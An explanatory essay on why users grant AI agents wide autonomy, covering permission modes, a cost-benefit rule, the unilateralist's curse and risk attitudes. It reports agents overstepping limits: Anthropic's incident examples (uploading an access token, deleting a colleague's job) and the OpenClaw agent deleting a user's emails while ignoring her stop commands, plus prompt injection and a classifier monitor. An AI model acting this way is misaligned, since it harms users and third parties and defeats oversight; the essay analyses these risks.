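# Why some people give AI agents wide autonomy: misjudged risk or greater willingness to take it

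## Granting autonomy to an AI agent, and four reasons users differ

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. A chatbot can write out a command for a person to run, but an agent runs the command itself, takes in the result and goes on to the next step, often for many steps in a row. Most agents today combine a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) with software that lets the model operate other programs.

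There is no agreed definition beyond that. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents using four conditions for inclusion rather than a definition. Each system had to work with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change things in its surroundings (in practice, have write access to a computer) and cope with instructions that leave the details open. The 30 are a mixture of chat applications with tools attached, agents that operate a web browser, and products that companies use to automate office work. Staufer, Feng and colleagues also point out that agents raise a different worry from chatbots because an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot usually does harm when somebody acts on its output.

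How much an agent does without its user is separate from how capable it is. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision. According to the essay, a highly capable agent that has to consult its user before each action has little autonomy, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. The essay grades agents by the user's remaining role. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator who makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. At the highest, the user is an observer who can read the activity log and switch the agent off but has no other control.

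Developers set the limits on an agent's autonomy, but in many products users choose within them, and their choices vary widely. Some grant wide autonomy, meaning the agent takes most actions without asking first, while others approve every step. People who grant wide autonomy may underestimate the danger. They may understand the danger but accept more of it, or want something that other users don't. Or they may have safer tasks, or have kept the default setting.

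### How permission settings work

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the agent writes a command to delete an old folder that looks useless. Before the command runs, the software around the model pauses and shows it to the user, who approves or refuses it. This request to approve a single action is called a permission prompt. The user has to judge both what the command will do and whether it fits the task, and can seldom prepare for either because the agent makes up its commands as it works. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about these prompts. Some practitioners read each request carefully, and some skim it for a file name. Others approve by default, or give blanket permission while keeping passwords and certain commands off limits.

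A permission prompt is meant to catch overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the ones that matched. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

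Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six settings, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what goes ahead without a prompt under each. In Manual mode that is reading files and little else. One step up, the agent also edits files inside the folder it is working in, and the user looks over the changes afterwards. In auto mode nearly everything goes ahead, but a second AI model, the classifier, checks the riskier actions before they run. It blocks those that exceed the request, and those that hostile text in a file or web page seems to have prompted. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the prompts come back. Bypass mode drops the classifier too. (The remaining two settings have narrower uses: one lets the agent plan without editing, and the other refuses anything the user has not approved in advance.)

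In bypass mode, an AI agent takes almost every action without asking for permission. A few actions still trigger a permission prompt, such as a command to delete the user's entire home directory. Anthropic tells users to use bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container (a sealed-off compartment on a computer) without internet access. The first time someone starts an interactive session in this mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does unchecked. Users who accept do not normally see the dialog again.

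OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has two separate settings that control its autonomy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the "sandbox mode" sets what the agent can technically access, and the "approval policy" sets when it must stop and ask. The common sandbox modes range from read-only, through access to the current workspace, to full access. The approval policies range from asking before any command outside a trusted set, through asking only when the agent needs to leave the sandbox, to never asking. A user can combine read-only access with never asking, so that the agent works without interrupting anyone but can't change any files. OpenAI labels the combination of no sandbox and no approvals, nicknamed "yolo" on the command line, "not recommended".

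Not every product offers the full range of autonomy. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended towards one of two extremes: frequent prompts, which give the user control but constantly interrupt them, or automated review, which the user cannot see into and can do little to steer. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to turn this off. Its agent mode, which drives a remote browser, did not let them set any permissions for that browser. Defaults have also changed since those tests. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the main paid plans began to open in auto mode, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its other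 apps.

### A rule for the choice

The choice between prompts and wide autonomy is a trade of a fairly certain gain against an uncertain loss. A user grants wide autonomy when

b − λ × p × s × L

is positive. Here b is the benefit to the user of not having to approve each step, p is the user's own estimate of the chance of failure, and L is the total loss that a failure would cause, to everyone. The share of that loss which the user counts is s. Finally λ (lambda) is the weight the user puts on risk. At λ = 1 the user is neutral, and treats a 4% chance of losing £2,000 as equal to a certain bill of £80. Above 1 the user is cautious, and below 1 risk-seeking.

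Autonomy mostly saves the user time and attention. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who complained that with permission prompts on, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". An agent that doesn't have to stop for approval can also work while its user sleeps. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has finished code waiting for review in the morning.

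Several kinds of accident contribute to p. In describing their classifier, Anthropic's engineers list four ways an agent comes to do something dangerous. It may take initiative beyond what the user would approve, or misunderstand how much a command will affect. Hostile instructions in something it reads may hijack it, which is known as prompt injection. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, which the engineers had not seen in practice at the time of writing. Anthropic's internal incident log gives some examples for L. One agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted changes to a live database. L depends heavily on where the agent runs. A mistake that would destroy a live database does almost no harm in a container that holds a spare copy, so a user who works that way can be right to grant full auto-approve.

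Another of the engineers' cases illustrates s. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job may have belonged to somebody else, in which case deleting it would destroy a colleague's work and the user would lose nothing.

The rule makes two simplifications, neither of which matters much for telling the reasons apart. Strictly, p is the extra chance of failure from giving up the prompts, because people who approve every action still let some failures through. The rule also represents a person's attitude to risk with one multiplier, whereas economists usually assume that each further pound lost hurts more than the one before.

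### Four users who choose the same setting

Suppose a web developer wants an agent to tidy up a client's website overnight. Giving it wide autonomy, with no approval prompts, would save the developer time worth £50. The true chance that the agent deletes something it should have left alone is 4%, and fixing that would cost £2,000, of which the developer would bear £500 and the client £1,500. The expected loss is 4% of £2,000, or £80, which is £30 more than the time saved is worth. Someone who knows these figures, counts the client's loss as well as the developer's, and is neutral about risk would keep the prompts on.

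Four developers in this position do not. User A thinks the chance of failure is only 1%. User B knows it is 4% but counts only the £500 that B would lose. User C knows it is 4% and counts all £2,000, but has a λ of 0.5, so an expected loss of £80 counts as only £40. User D has a grudge against the client and would welcome the damage, so D counts the loss as a gain, which amounts to setting s at −1.

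| User | Estimated chance (p) | Loss counted (s × L) | Risk weight (λ) | Result of the rule | Result once the user knows the true 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | £2,000 | 1 | 50 − 20 = +£30 | 50 − 80 = −£30 |
| B | 4% | £500 | 1 | 50 − 20 = +£30 | +£30 |
| C | 4% | £2,000 | 0.5 | 50 − 40 = +£10 | +£10 |
| D | 4% | −£2,000 | 1 | 50 + 80 = +£130 | +£130 |

All four results are positive, so all four developers choose the same setting. When they learn the true figure, A's result drops below zero and A goes back to approving actions. The other three already had the right figure, so their results and settings don't change.

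B and C do take risk into account. If the true chance were 12%, B would expect to lose £60 of their own money for a £50 gain and would stop. C would stop at anything above 5%. At 4%, neither has an error to correct. For D, a higher chance of damage makes granting autonomy more attractive. If D instructs the agent to do the damage, p approaches 1 and the result approaches £2,050.

A user's risk estimate is what they believe about how likely and how bad a failure would be. In this example, A puts the chance of a £2,000 failure at 1%, and the others put it at 4%. Estimation error is the gap between a user's estimate and the truth, and it varies independently from user to user. A's estimate is three percentage points too low. An error changes what a user does only if it moves the estimate past the break-even point, which here is 2.5% (£50 divided by £2,000). Someone who believed 3% or 9% would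 also be wrong but would still keep the prompts on. So among users who differ only in their estimates, the ones who grant wide autonomy are the ones who guessed too low. This is the mechanism behind what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

Shared bias is a misjudgement that most users make in the same direction. A's estimate of 1% could come from shared bias or from estimation error, and only other people's estimates can show which. If those estimates scatter on both sides of 4%, A happened to guess low, and pooling them helps because the average is near 4%. If most of them are near 1%, perhaps because everyone has watched the same polished demonstration, the bias is shared and the average is about as wrong as A's estimate.

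Risk appetite is how much risk a user accepts for a given benefit once the risk estimate is fixed. For a benefit of £50, C will accept up to £100 of expected loss, while a risk-neutral user will accept up to £50. OpenAI is referring to risk appetite when it invites people to configure Codex "based on your risk tolerance".

External loss is the part of a loss that falls on people other than the user, here the client's £1,500. B leaves it out of the calculation. B is easy to confuse with a person who mistakenly believes that a failure would cost only £500 in total, since both do the same arithmetic. Seeing the real bill would lead that person to turn the prompts back on, but not B, who already knows the full amount.

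Intent is what the user wants the agent to achieve, which may include harm to others. A, B and C all want a tidy website and would rather the failure didn't happen. D has a different aim, which does not depend on any estimate of p, however accurate.

Real people can fit more than one of these descriptions at once. For example, a developer might believe the chance is 2% and count half of the loss. The rule then gives 50 − 20, or +£30. If the developer learns that the chance is actually 4%, the rule gives 50 − 40, or +£10, so correcting the misconception doesn't change the setting.

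It matters which reason applies. A warning that states the true failure rate corrects A, if users read and believe it, but it doesn't change B, C or D, who already believed that figure.

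## The case that users who grant the most autonomy have misjudged the risk

User A turned off the permission prompts because A underestimated the risk, while users who overestimated it kept them on. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyzed how this asymmetry affects a group in which any one member can act for everybody. They were not writing about AI agents, but theirs is the most developed argument that the boldest people in a group have made a mistake.

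### The unilateralist's curse

One of their examples concerns twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that spraying would do more good than harm and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for all twenty. A historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing that a few of them "could do little harm". Many people could have imported rabbits, and only one had to think it was a good idea.

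In the model, N actors all want an initiative to go ahead if it would do more good than harm overall, and each can carry it out alone. Nobody knows the initiative's true value, V*. Each actor's estimate is V* plus an independent random error d, and an actor goes ahead whenever their own estimate is above zero.

Suppose V* is negative, so that nobody ought to act. An actor will go ahead by mistake only if the error is larger than −V*, the amount needed to lift the estimate above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, each actor correctly holds back with probability F(−V*). Since the errors are independent, all N hold back with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

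P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, F(1) is about 0.84, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time.

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one acts | Highest estimate in the group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | −1.00 |
| 4 | 50% | +0.03 |
| 5 | 58% | +0.16 |
| 20 | 97% | +0.87 |

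The last column shows why P rises as the group grows. The average estimate stays close to the true value of −1, but the highest estimate climbs, and the outcome depends on the highest estimate. Unless there is a limit to how wrong people can be, P approaches 1 as more people become able to act.

A group of this kind almost never misses a good initiative, but it often goes ahead with ones it shouldn't. If V* is +1, a single cautious actor will miss the opportunity 16% of the time, but five actors will miss it only if all of them underestimate it, which happens about once in 10,000 cases.

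### Independent error and shared bias

Everyone in the model has good intentions and is as likely to guess the value of acting too low as too high. The group still acts too often, because people who guess low don't act and their guesses have no effect on the outcome. A user who went ahead may therefore be as sensible and well-meaning as the nineteen who did not.

In a note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a 2013 working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas considered the case where everyone's errors lean in the same direction because optimism pushes the typical estimate above the truth. They called this problem "unrelated to the curse". Suppose optimism adds 1.5 to every estimate. If the true value, V*, is −1, the typical actor believes it is +0.5, and a single actor goes ahead 69% of the time. Adding actors makes a wrong decision more likely, but it was already likely with only one.

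Pooling people's risk estimates corrects independent errors but not a shared bias. Other people's choices can suggest which kind of error users are making. If most people who looked at a risky task would switch their agent to full auto-approve, shared bias is the more likely form of misjudgement. If most would keep the prompts and only a few would turn them off, independent error fits better, although differences in risk appetite would also produce that pattern.

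Bostrom and colleagues modelled the unilateralist's curse on the winner's curse in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field, each has its own uncertain estimate of how much oil there is. If the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest one wins and usually pays too much. Bidders want the field for themselves, whereas actors in the unilateralist's curse want what is best for everyone, but in both cases the highest estimate decides the outcome and is usually too high.

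### What a careful actor would do

Experienced bidders bid less than their estimate because winning would mean that everyone else thought the field was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues worked out the equivalent for a group whose members can each act alone, which is to go ahead only if your estimate is above a positive threshold. Assuming that true values are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread as the errors, they put the best threshold at 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

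Suppose there are two actors. An actor with an estimate of 0.54 and no other information should expect a true value of about 0.27, because under these assumptions half of any estimate is noise on average. But the actor's choice matters only if the other person holds back. If the other person also acts only at 0.54 or above, holding back means their estimate was lower. That is evidence against the initiative, just strong enough to bring the expected value down from 0.27 to zero.

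With four actors using a threshold of 1, the chance that somebody carries out an initiative worth −1 falls from 50% to about 9%. The chance that somebody carries out an initiative worth +1 also falls, from near certainty to 94%, so the group misses some good opportunities.

Fully rational people with a common goal would not always act when their own impression is favourable. The reasoning comes from work on juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who vote strategically and must reach a unanimous verdict. A juror's vote changes the result only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror with private doubts may set them aside. When every juror reasons this way, a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person.

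The same logic applies to unilateral action, where your choice matters only if everybody else holds back. Suppose that an initiative is equally likely to be good or bad, that 15 actors each have a private impression of it that is right 75% of the time, and that each plans to act if their impression is favourable. One of them, Maria, has a favourable impression. If anyone else acts, her decision makes no difference. If nobody else does, the other 14 must all have unfavourable impressions. Hers cancels one of these, and each of the remaining 13 triples the odds that the initiative is bad. The odds against it are then 3 to the power of 13, or about 1.6 million to one, so Maria should hold back.

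So the plan is not an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that nobody would want to depart from while the others kept to theirs. Everyone holding back regardless of what they think is not an equilibrium either. Maria would then learn nothing from the others' inaction, and her own impression, which is right three times out of four, would be a good reason to act.

The solution is to act on a favourable impression only some of the time. In the equilibrium where all 15 follow the same rule, each acts on a favourable impression about 15% of the time. At that rate, the inaction of the other 14 is just enough evidence against the initiative to cancel one favourable impression, so an actor who has one is indifferent between acting and not acting. A bad initiative then goes ahead about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all 15 simply followed their impressions. In the 2013 working paper, Bostrom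 and colleagues made a similar point with a signal light that is right 75% of the time, and noted that the chance of acting on it should fall as the group grows.

This result limits what the curse can explain. Having many actors makes a bad outcome nearly inevitable only when people take their impressions at face value. Rational actors still do poorly if they can't talk to each other, since 43% is a high rate for something nobody would want if they knew the facts.

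### Whether people reason this way

Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could do these calculations, because people only approximate ideal reasoners and real choices seldom come with a single number for their value. Laboratory evidence mostly supports their doubts.

Esponda and Vespa (2012), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, designed a voting game that removed nearly all of the arithmetic. A computer drew one ball from a jar of red and blue balls. The participant and two computer players then voted on its colour, and the participant earned $2 if the majority was right. Only the computer players could see the ball, but the participant knew the rule they followed. When the ball was red, both voted red. When it was blue, each voted blue with a stated probability and red otherwise.

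The best vote in this game is always blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red, because the participant's vote matters only when the two computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. After many rounds, 79% of participants who got no feedback still missed this, as did 50% of those who got detailed feedback after each round. The published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (2014), gives the range as 50 to 80%.

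Esponda and Vespa then let a new set of participants see the computers' votes before casting their own. Only 22% of them got it wrong, so people could work out what a split vote meant once they saw it. But when Esponda and Vespa gave the successful participants the original version, with the votes hidden, 79% failed. They had trouble reasoning from an event they had to imagine.

Other findings are more mixed. In experiments Ward describes in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, a large share of participants voted in several versions of a jury game as though they understood when their vote would count, but they largely failed to do so in another version. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023) found in *Contingent Belief Updating* that people depart further from correct probability reasoning when they consider information they might receive than when they have received it.

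None of these experiments involved AI agents, but an ordinary agent user faces a harder problem than Esponda and Vespa's participants did. Suppose a team member is deciding whether to let an agent change a shared database without asking. To reason like Maria, they would have to know how many colleagues could do the same, how reliable their own judgement is, and what rule the others follow. The settings menu shows none of this. The user can't see which colleagues decided against wide autonomy, so they would have to imagine that reluctance and then learn from it, which most participants couldn't do. I also suspect that hardly anyone thinks of a permission setting as a group decision.

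### From the model to agent users

In its strict form, the curse applies only when everybody shares the loss and a single grant of autonomy is enough to cause it. A team whose agents can all write to one live database meets both conditions, because one member's unsupervised agent can destroy everybody's data. Neither condition holds for twenty freelancers on separate laptops, because a mistake on one laptop doesn't affect the others.

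Most individual users are closer to the freelancers, and a weaker version of the argument applies to them. If granting wide autonomy has a true value of −1 for each user, about 16% will still grant it, having overestimated its value by about 1.5 on average. Unlike the chance of a shared disaster, this share doesn't rise with the number of users.

Bostrom and colleagues noted that the model also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block an initiative. Suppose five departments of a company each have to approve an agent before staff can use it, and the agent would be worth +1 to the company. The chance that at least one department wrongly refuses is 58%. Some people may therefore supervise their agents closely because the most pessimistic decision-maker at their company made that choice for them.

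Experience with agents could easily produce independent errors in users' estimates of risk. In the website example, where an agent fails on 4% of nights, a user has a 44% chance of getting through twenty nights without a failure. Two people with the same agent and the same kind of work could therefore reach very different estimates by luck.

Most users probably share other errors. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, who says a system that gets 95% of single steps right "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If each step succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all twenty go well is only 36%. Someone who watches an agent handle one step after another without trouble will tend to overestimate its chance of completing the whole task. Enthusiastic accounts also encourage overestimates.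 Goldman describes a post by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who wrote of waking up to find that his agent had read documents, drafted three project plans and booked his travel. One such post can give thousands of readers the same overly optimistic estimate.

Breeanna Whitehead, an AI consultant, also told Goldman that most people either trust agents too much and have to clean up afterwards, or check every output and wonder why they are saving no time. The model of independent error predicts errors in both directions. But this is one consultant's impression of her clients, who may differ as much in their work as in their judgement.

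### The safety researcher's inbox

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that she ran on a Mac mini at home and had connected to her email. She had asked it to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, it began deleting messages in bulk, and she had to run to the computer because she could not stop it from her phone. Screenshots described in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* show her repeatedly telling it to stop while it carried on.

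Yue wrote on the social network X, "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks." The toy inbox was a small one she used for testing. Her real inbox, she explained, was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait.

Yue doesn't seem to have had much appetite for risk. She had tested the routine before using it on real messages, told the agent to wait for her approval, and deleted the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in its configuration files. People who are content to gamble with their email don't usually take those precautions. The emails were also her own, so she wasn't shifting the loss to somebody else. She misjudged the risk because she thought the agent would ask first, when she had in fact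 granted it wide autonomy without meaning to. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws the lesson that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily a boundary that the software enforces.

The weeks of testing were also less informative than they looked, because the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction and so could not reveal the failure however many times she ran the test. Anyone who tests an agent on a small sample before giving it the real task could be misled in the same way, so the error looks more like a bias many users share than one person's unlucky guess. If so, the case supports the view that bold users misjudge the risk, but it gives little support to the unilateralist's curse, which depends on independent errors.

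It is also a single case, and she gave her explanation after the loss, when "I was overconfident" is easier to say than "I knew it might happen". Her actions beforehand are better evidence, and they fit that explanation. She works on AI safety, and if she can make this mistake, general knowledge about AI is probably not much protection against it.

### Whether the boldest users may be right

The argument so far assumes that wide autonomy is a bad idea for these users. The formula for P starts from a negative V* and can't show that V* is negative. If the true chance of failure in the website example were 2%, the expected loss would be £40 and the time saved would be worth £50. User A would then have made the right choice, even though A's estimate of 1% was still too low, and the developers who kept the prompts on would have made a mistake.

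Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argued that the benefits of unilateral action far outweigh the costs in most areas. His examples of people who did a great deal of good by acting against the prevailing view include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. He wrote that many things already hold people back, including conformity, loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do something. He argued that people who want others to refrain from unilateral action should point to specific harms rather than a general heuristic.

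Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this. They advised people in such situations to become less ready to act alone, which they called the principle of conformity, but admitted it was not at all clear that the world would have been better off if everyone had followed it. In the 2013 version they called it "embarrassing" that the principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church. They replied that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that humanity may have been lucky, as a gambler with a foolish system sometimes is. They also suggested that people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. In that case, they accepted, removing the curse but not the deference could make matters worse.

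The possibility of too much deference matters for agents. Whitehead told Goldman that agents can do more than most people let them, though less than the hype suggests. Suppose she is right, and granting wide autonomy for some task is worth +0.5, but the typical user, out of general wariness, puts it at −0.5. With the same spread of errors as before, about 31% of users would grant it. They would be the most optimistic users, and they would all be right. To show that an unusually bold user has made a mistake, you therefore also need to know how often agents fail at that kind of task and how much damage the failures do.

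Some of the heroes in Hornbein's argument are also awkward examples for either side. A commenter on his post pointed out that the curse assumes everybody is pursuing the same good. Galileo and the Church disagreed about what was good, and many of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, were involved in what the papers revealed. When people's aims differ, the one who acts alone may have estimated the consequences no differently from anyone else. The same goes for agent users, so we should be careful about treating their boldness as a sign that they misjudged the risk in either direction.

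Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory but argued that in practice institutions often already deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should pass it on to the next stage of development, because later stages exist to catch side effects. Similarly, most entrepreneurs overestimate their chances, but society gains from their trying anyway.

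Much work with coding agents looks like Armstrong's drug example. A developer can let an agent write code unsupervised overnight, then run tests on it, have a colleague read it, and throw it away if it's bad. An overoptimistic estimate does little harm when somebody catches the mistake in the morning. Yue's inbox had no such check. The agent had already done the damage by the time she reached the computer, and the same would be true of an agent that sends an embarrassing message to a client or pays the wrong person.

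Armstrong thought the curse deserved attention in three areas: tail risks (very unlikely but extremely harmful outcomes), weakly regulated activities, and new technologies. Tail risks are a problem partly because there is so little data on them. Estimates therefore depend on each person's assumptions and differ more widely, which makes the curse stronger. If the standard deviation of the errors in the earlier example is 2 instead of 1, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead rises from 58% to 84%. His example of weak regulation was lead in petrol, because governments in the 1920s had no effective way to catch the harm. New technologies often arrive before there are rules for them.

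He said artificial intelligence belonged in all three areas, but he specified future AI and excluded the systems of 2016. Today's agents are plainly a new technology. Whether giving an agent autonomy carries a tail risk depends on what the agent can reach. An agent sealed in a container carries hardly any, but one that can change a hospital's live records could seriously harm people who had no say in how much autonomy it was given. In that case, the chance that one of many staff members is too optimistic is worth taking seriously.

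## The case that these users accept more risk or want different things

A hospital employee who lets an agent change live records without asking may know roughly how often agents damage a record and go ahead anyway, because they mind the risk less than their colleagues do or because other people would suffer the consequences. The model behind the unilateralist's curse doesn't cover such people, because it assumes that everyone wants what is best for the whole group.

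In a footnote to their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues wrote that self-interested people can decide wrongly for two reasons, judged by the common good. An action may be good for them but bad overall, or they may overestimate how good it is for them.

Only overestimation resembles the curse. Suppose each of twenty colleagues could let an agent act freely on a shared database, and each would lose by doing so. Those who go ahead are the ones who most overrated their gain, and comparing estimates would help to stop them. If instead each would gain £30 and cost the company £60, all twenty will go ahead even if they all have the figures right. Comparing estimates would not stop them, because they have judged their own interests correctly.

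Agent users' interests can differ because someone else bears part of a loss, or because one user wants something that others don't. Users can also differ in their appetite for risk, which the footnote doesn't mention, even when each would bear the whole loss.

### Why two users can weigh the same risk differently

Suppose an agent saves a user time worth £50 and has a 1% chance of making a mistake that costs the user £2,000. The expected loss is £20, so a risk-neutral user accepts and gains £30 on average. Somebody who has only £2,100 and knows the same figures may well refuse, because the mistake would take almost everything they own.

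Economists usually explain the refusal with expected utility theory. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and the person picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. If an extra pound matters less the more you already have, a loss twice as large hurts more than twice as much. A common way to represent this is to set utility equal to the logarithm of wealth, which makes losing half your money equally bad whether you start with £200 or £200,000.

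A user with £2,100 who refuses keeps a utility of ln(2,100), or 7.650. If they accept, they end up with £2,150 when all goes well and £150 when it doesn't, so their expected utility is

0.99 × ln(2,150) + 0.01 × ln(150) = 7.647

This is slightly lower, so they refuse. Accepting would be as bad for them as losing about £6.50. In the rule for granting autonomy, they behave as though λ were about 2.8, and they would accept only if the chance of a mistake were below about 0.9%, whereas a risk-neutral user would accept anything up to 2.5%. Both users correctly believe that the chance is 1%.

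With £20,000 in the bank, the same person would accept. The mistake would now cost them a tenth of their money, and the offer would be worth almost £29 to them, close to the risk-neutral £30. So one user may look bolder than another only because they can better afford the loss.

Logarithmic utility can't explain why somebody with £20,000 might still refuse. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three papers for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, funded by OpenAI, describes a more general problem for expected utility theory that the economist Maurice Allais found in 1953. Given a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the certain million. Given a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of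 $5 million, most choose the chance of $5 million. But in both cases they are deciding whether to swap an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so expected utility theory can't produce both answers, whatever utilities are assigned to the sums.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory can. For a gamble with two outcomes, start with the worse one, which the person is sure to get at least. Then add the improvement that the better outcome would bring, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability:

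value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) equals p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) is smaller than p, the person gives less weight to a possible improvement and more to the worst case. A risk-seeking person's r(p) is larger than p.

The table applies this to the agent that saves £50 and might cause a £2,000 loss. The worse outcome is −£1,950 and the better one is +£50. For simplicity, utility equals money here.

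| r(p) | Attitude | Value at a 1% chance of failure | Value at a 4% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| p³ | very cautious | −£9 | −£181 |
| p² | cautious | +£10 | −£107 |
| p | neutral | +£30 | −£30 |
| √p | risk-seeking | +£40 | +£10 |

The person in the bottom row is much like user C. Buchak argues that such attitudes can be rational, because two people may want the same things equally and still differ over whether it is better to secure a moderate outcome or to keep a very good one possible. Defenders of expected utility theory reply that a rational person's choices have to satisfy certain axioms, and choices like those of Allais's subjects violate them. But they can explain C's choice with a utility curve that bends upwards, so it needn't be irrational on their view either. Even if it were, C's mistake would lie in how C handles the 4%, not in the figure itself.

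How often somebody uses an agent also affects how much risk it makes sense to accept. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that many people would decline a single coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, but would take a hundred of them. Similarly, over a hundred nights, the agent with a 1% chance of failure saves time worth £5,000, and the user ends up behind only if it fails three times or more, which happens about 8% of the time if the failures are independent. A heavy user can therefore reasonably accept a risk that an occasional user with the same attitude to risk refuses, as long as the first failure wouldn't ruin them.

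### How widely risk attitudes vary

The best-known measurements of risk attitudes come from lotteries. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an experiment in which the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safer lottery four times and then switches. Depending on the version of the experiment, 56 to 81% of participants were risk-averse and switched later, 13 to 29% switched at that point, and 6 to 15% were risk-seeking and switched earlier.

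If agent users are anything like this, most are risk-averse, and a user who seems bold may only be risk-neutral. When the chance of failure is 1%, granting wide autonomy has a positive expected gain, but many risk-averse users will still decline. The minority who grant it are choosing the option with the better average outcome. At 4%, a user who estimates the risk correctly would grant it only if they were more than mildly risk-seeking.

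Risk attitude also seems to be partly a stable trait. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and others, in which people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Their answers predicted how they behaved in experiments with real money. Attitudes to risk in different parts of life, such as driving, health and finance, were correlated at about 0.5, and a single underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation. However, people's ranking by willingness to take risks depends on which lottery method is used to measure it, so any single measurement of a user's appetite for risk is unreliable, even if the trait is real.

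Some direct evidence about AI comes from *You Shall Not Pass!*, for which Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 professional developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI to play a role in their work. Three language models sorted the written answers into five levels of autonomy, and two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with the models. In 74% of the answers, the developer would let AI act only with their approval, if at all. In the other 26%, AI could decide and act without it.

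Developers who said they were more comfortable with risk accepted more autonomy. A one standard deviation increase in risk tolerance raised the odds of letting AI act without requiring approval by 41%, which would turn a 26% chance into roughly 33%. Experience with AI had a somewhat smaller effect. Years of software experience and enthusiasm for new technology had no clear effect.

This supports the view that appetite matters, but the factors Choudhuri and colleagues measured, including task type, together explained only about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Lasting differences between developers that the survey didn't capture explained another 42% or so. These could include appetites that the questions measured badly, or beliefs about how reliable AI is. The answers also describe what developers at one company would like over the next few years, which may not match the settings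 they choose.

### When somebody else bears the loss

User B counted only the £500 that B would lose, leaving out the client's £1,500. A risk-neutral user who counts only their own share s of the loss grants autonomy whenever

p < b ÷ (s × L)

Granting an agent wide autonomy is worthwhile for everyone taken together only when the chance of failure, p, is below b ÷ L, the benefit divided by the total loss. User B bears only a quarter of the loss, so B will accept a chance of failure of up to 10%, four times the 2.5% limit for everyone.

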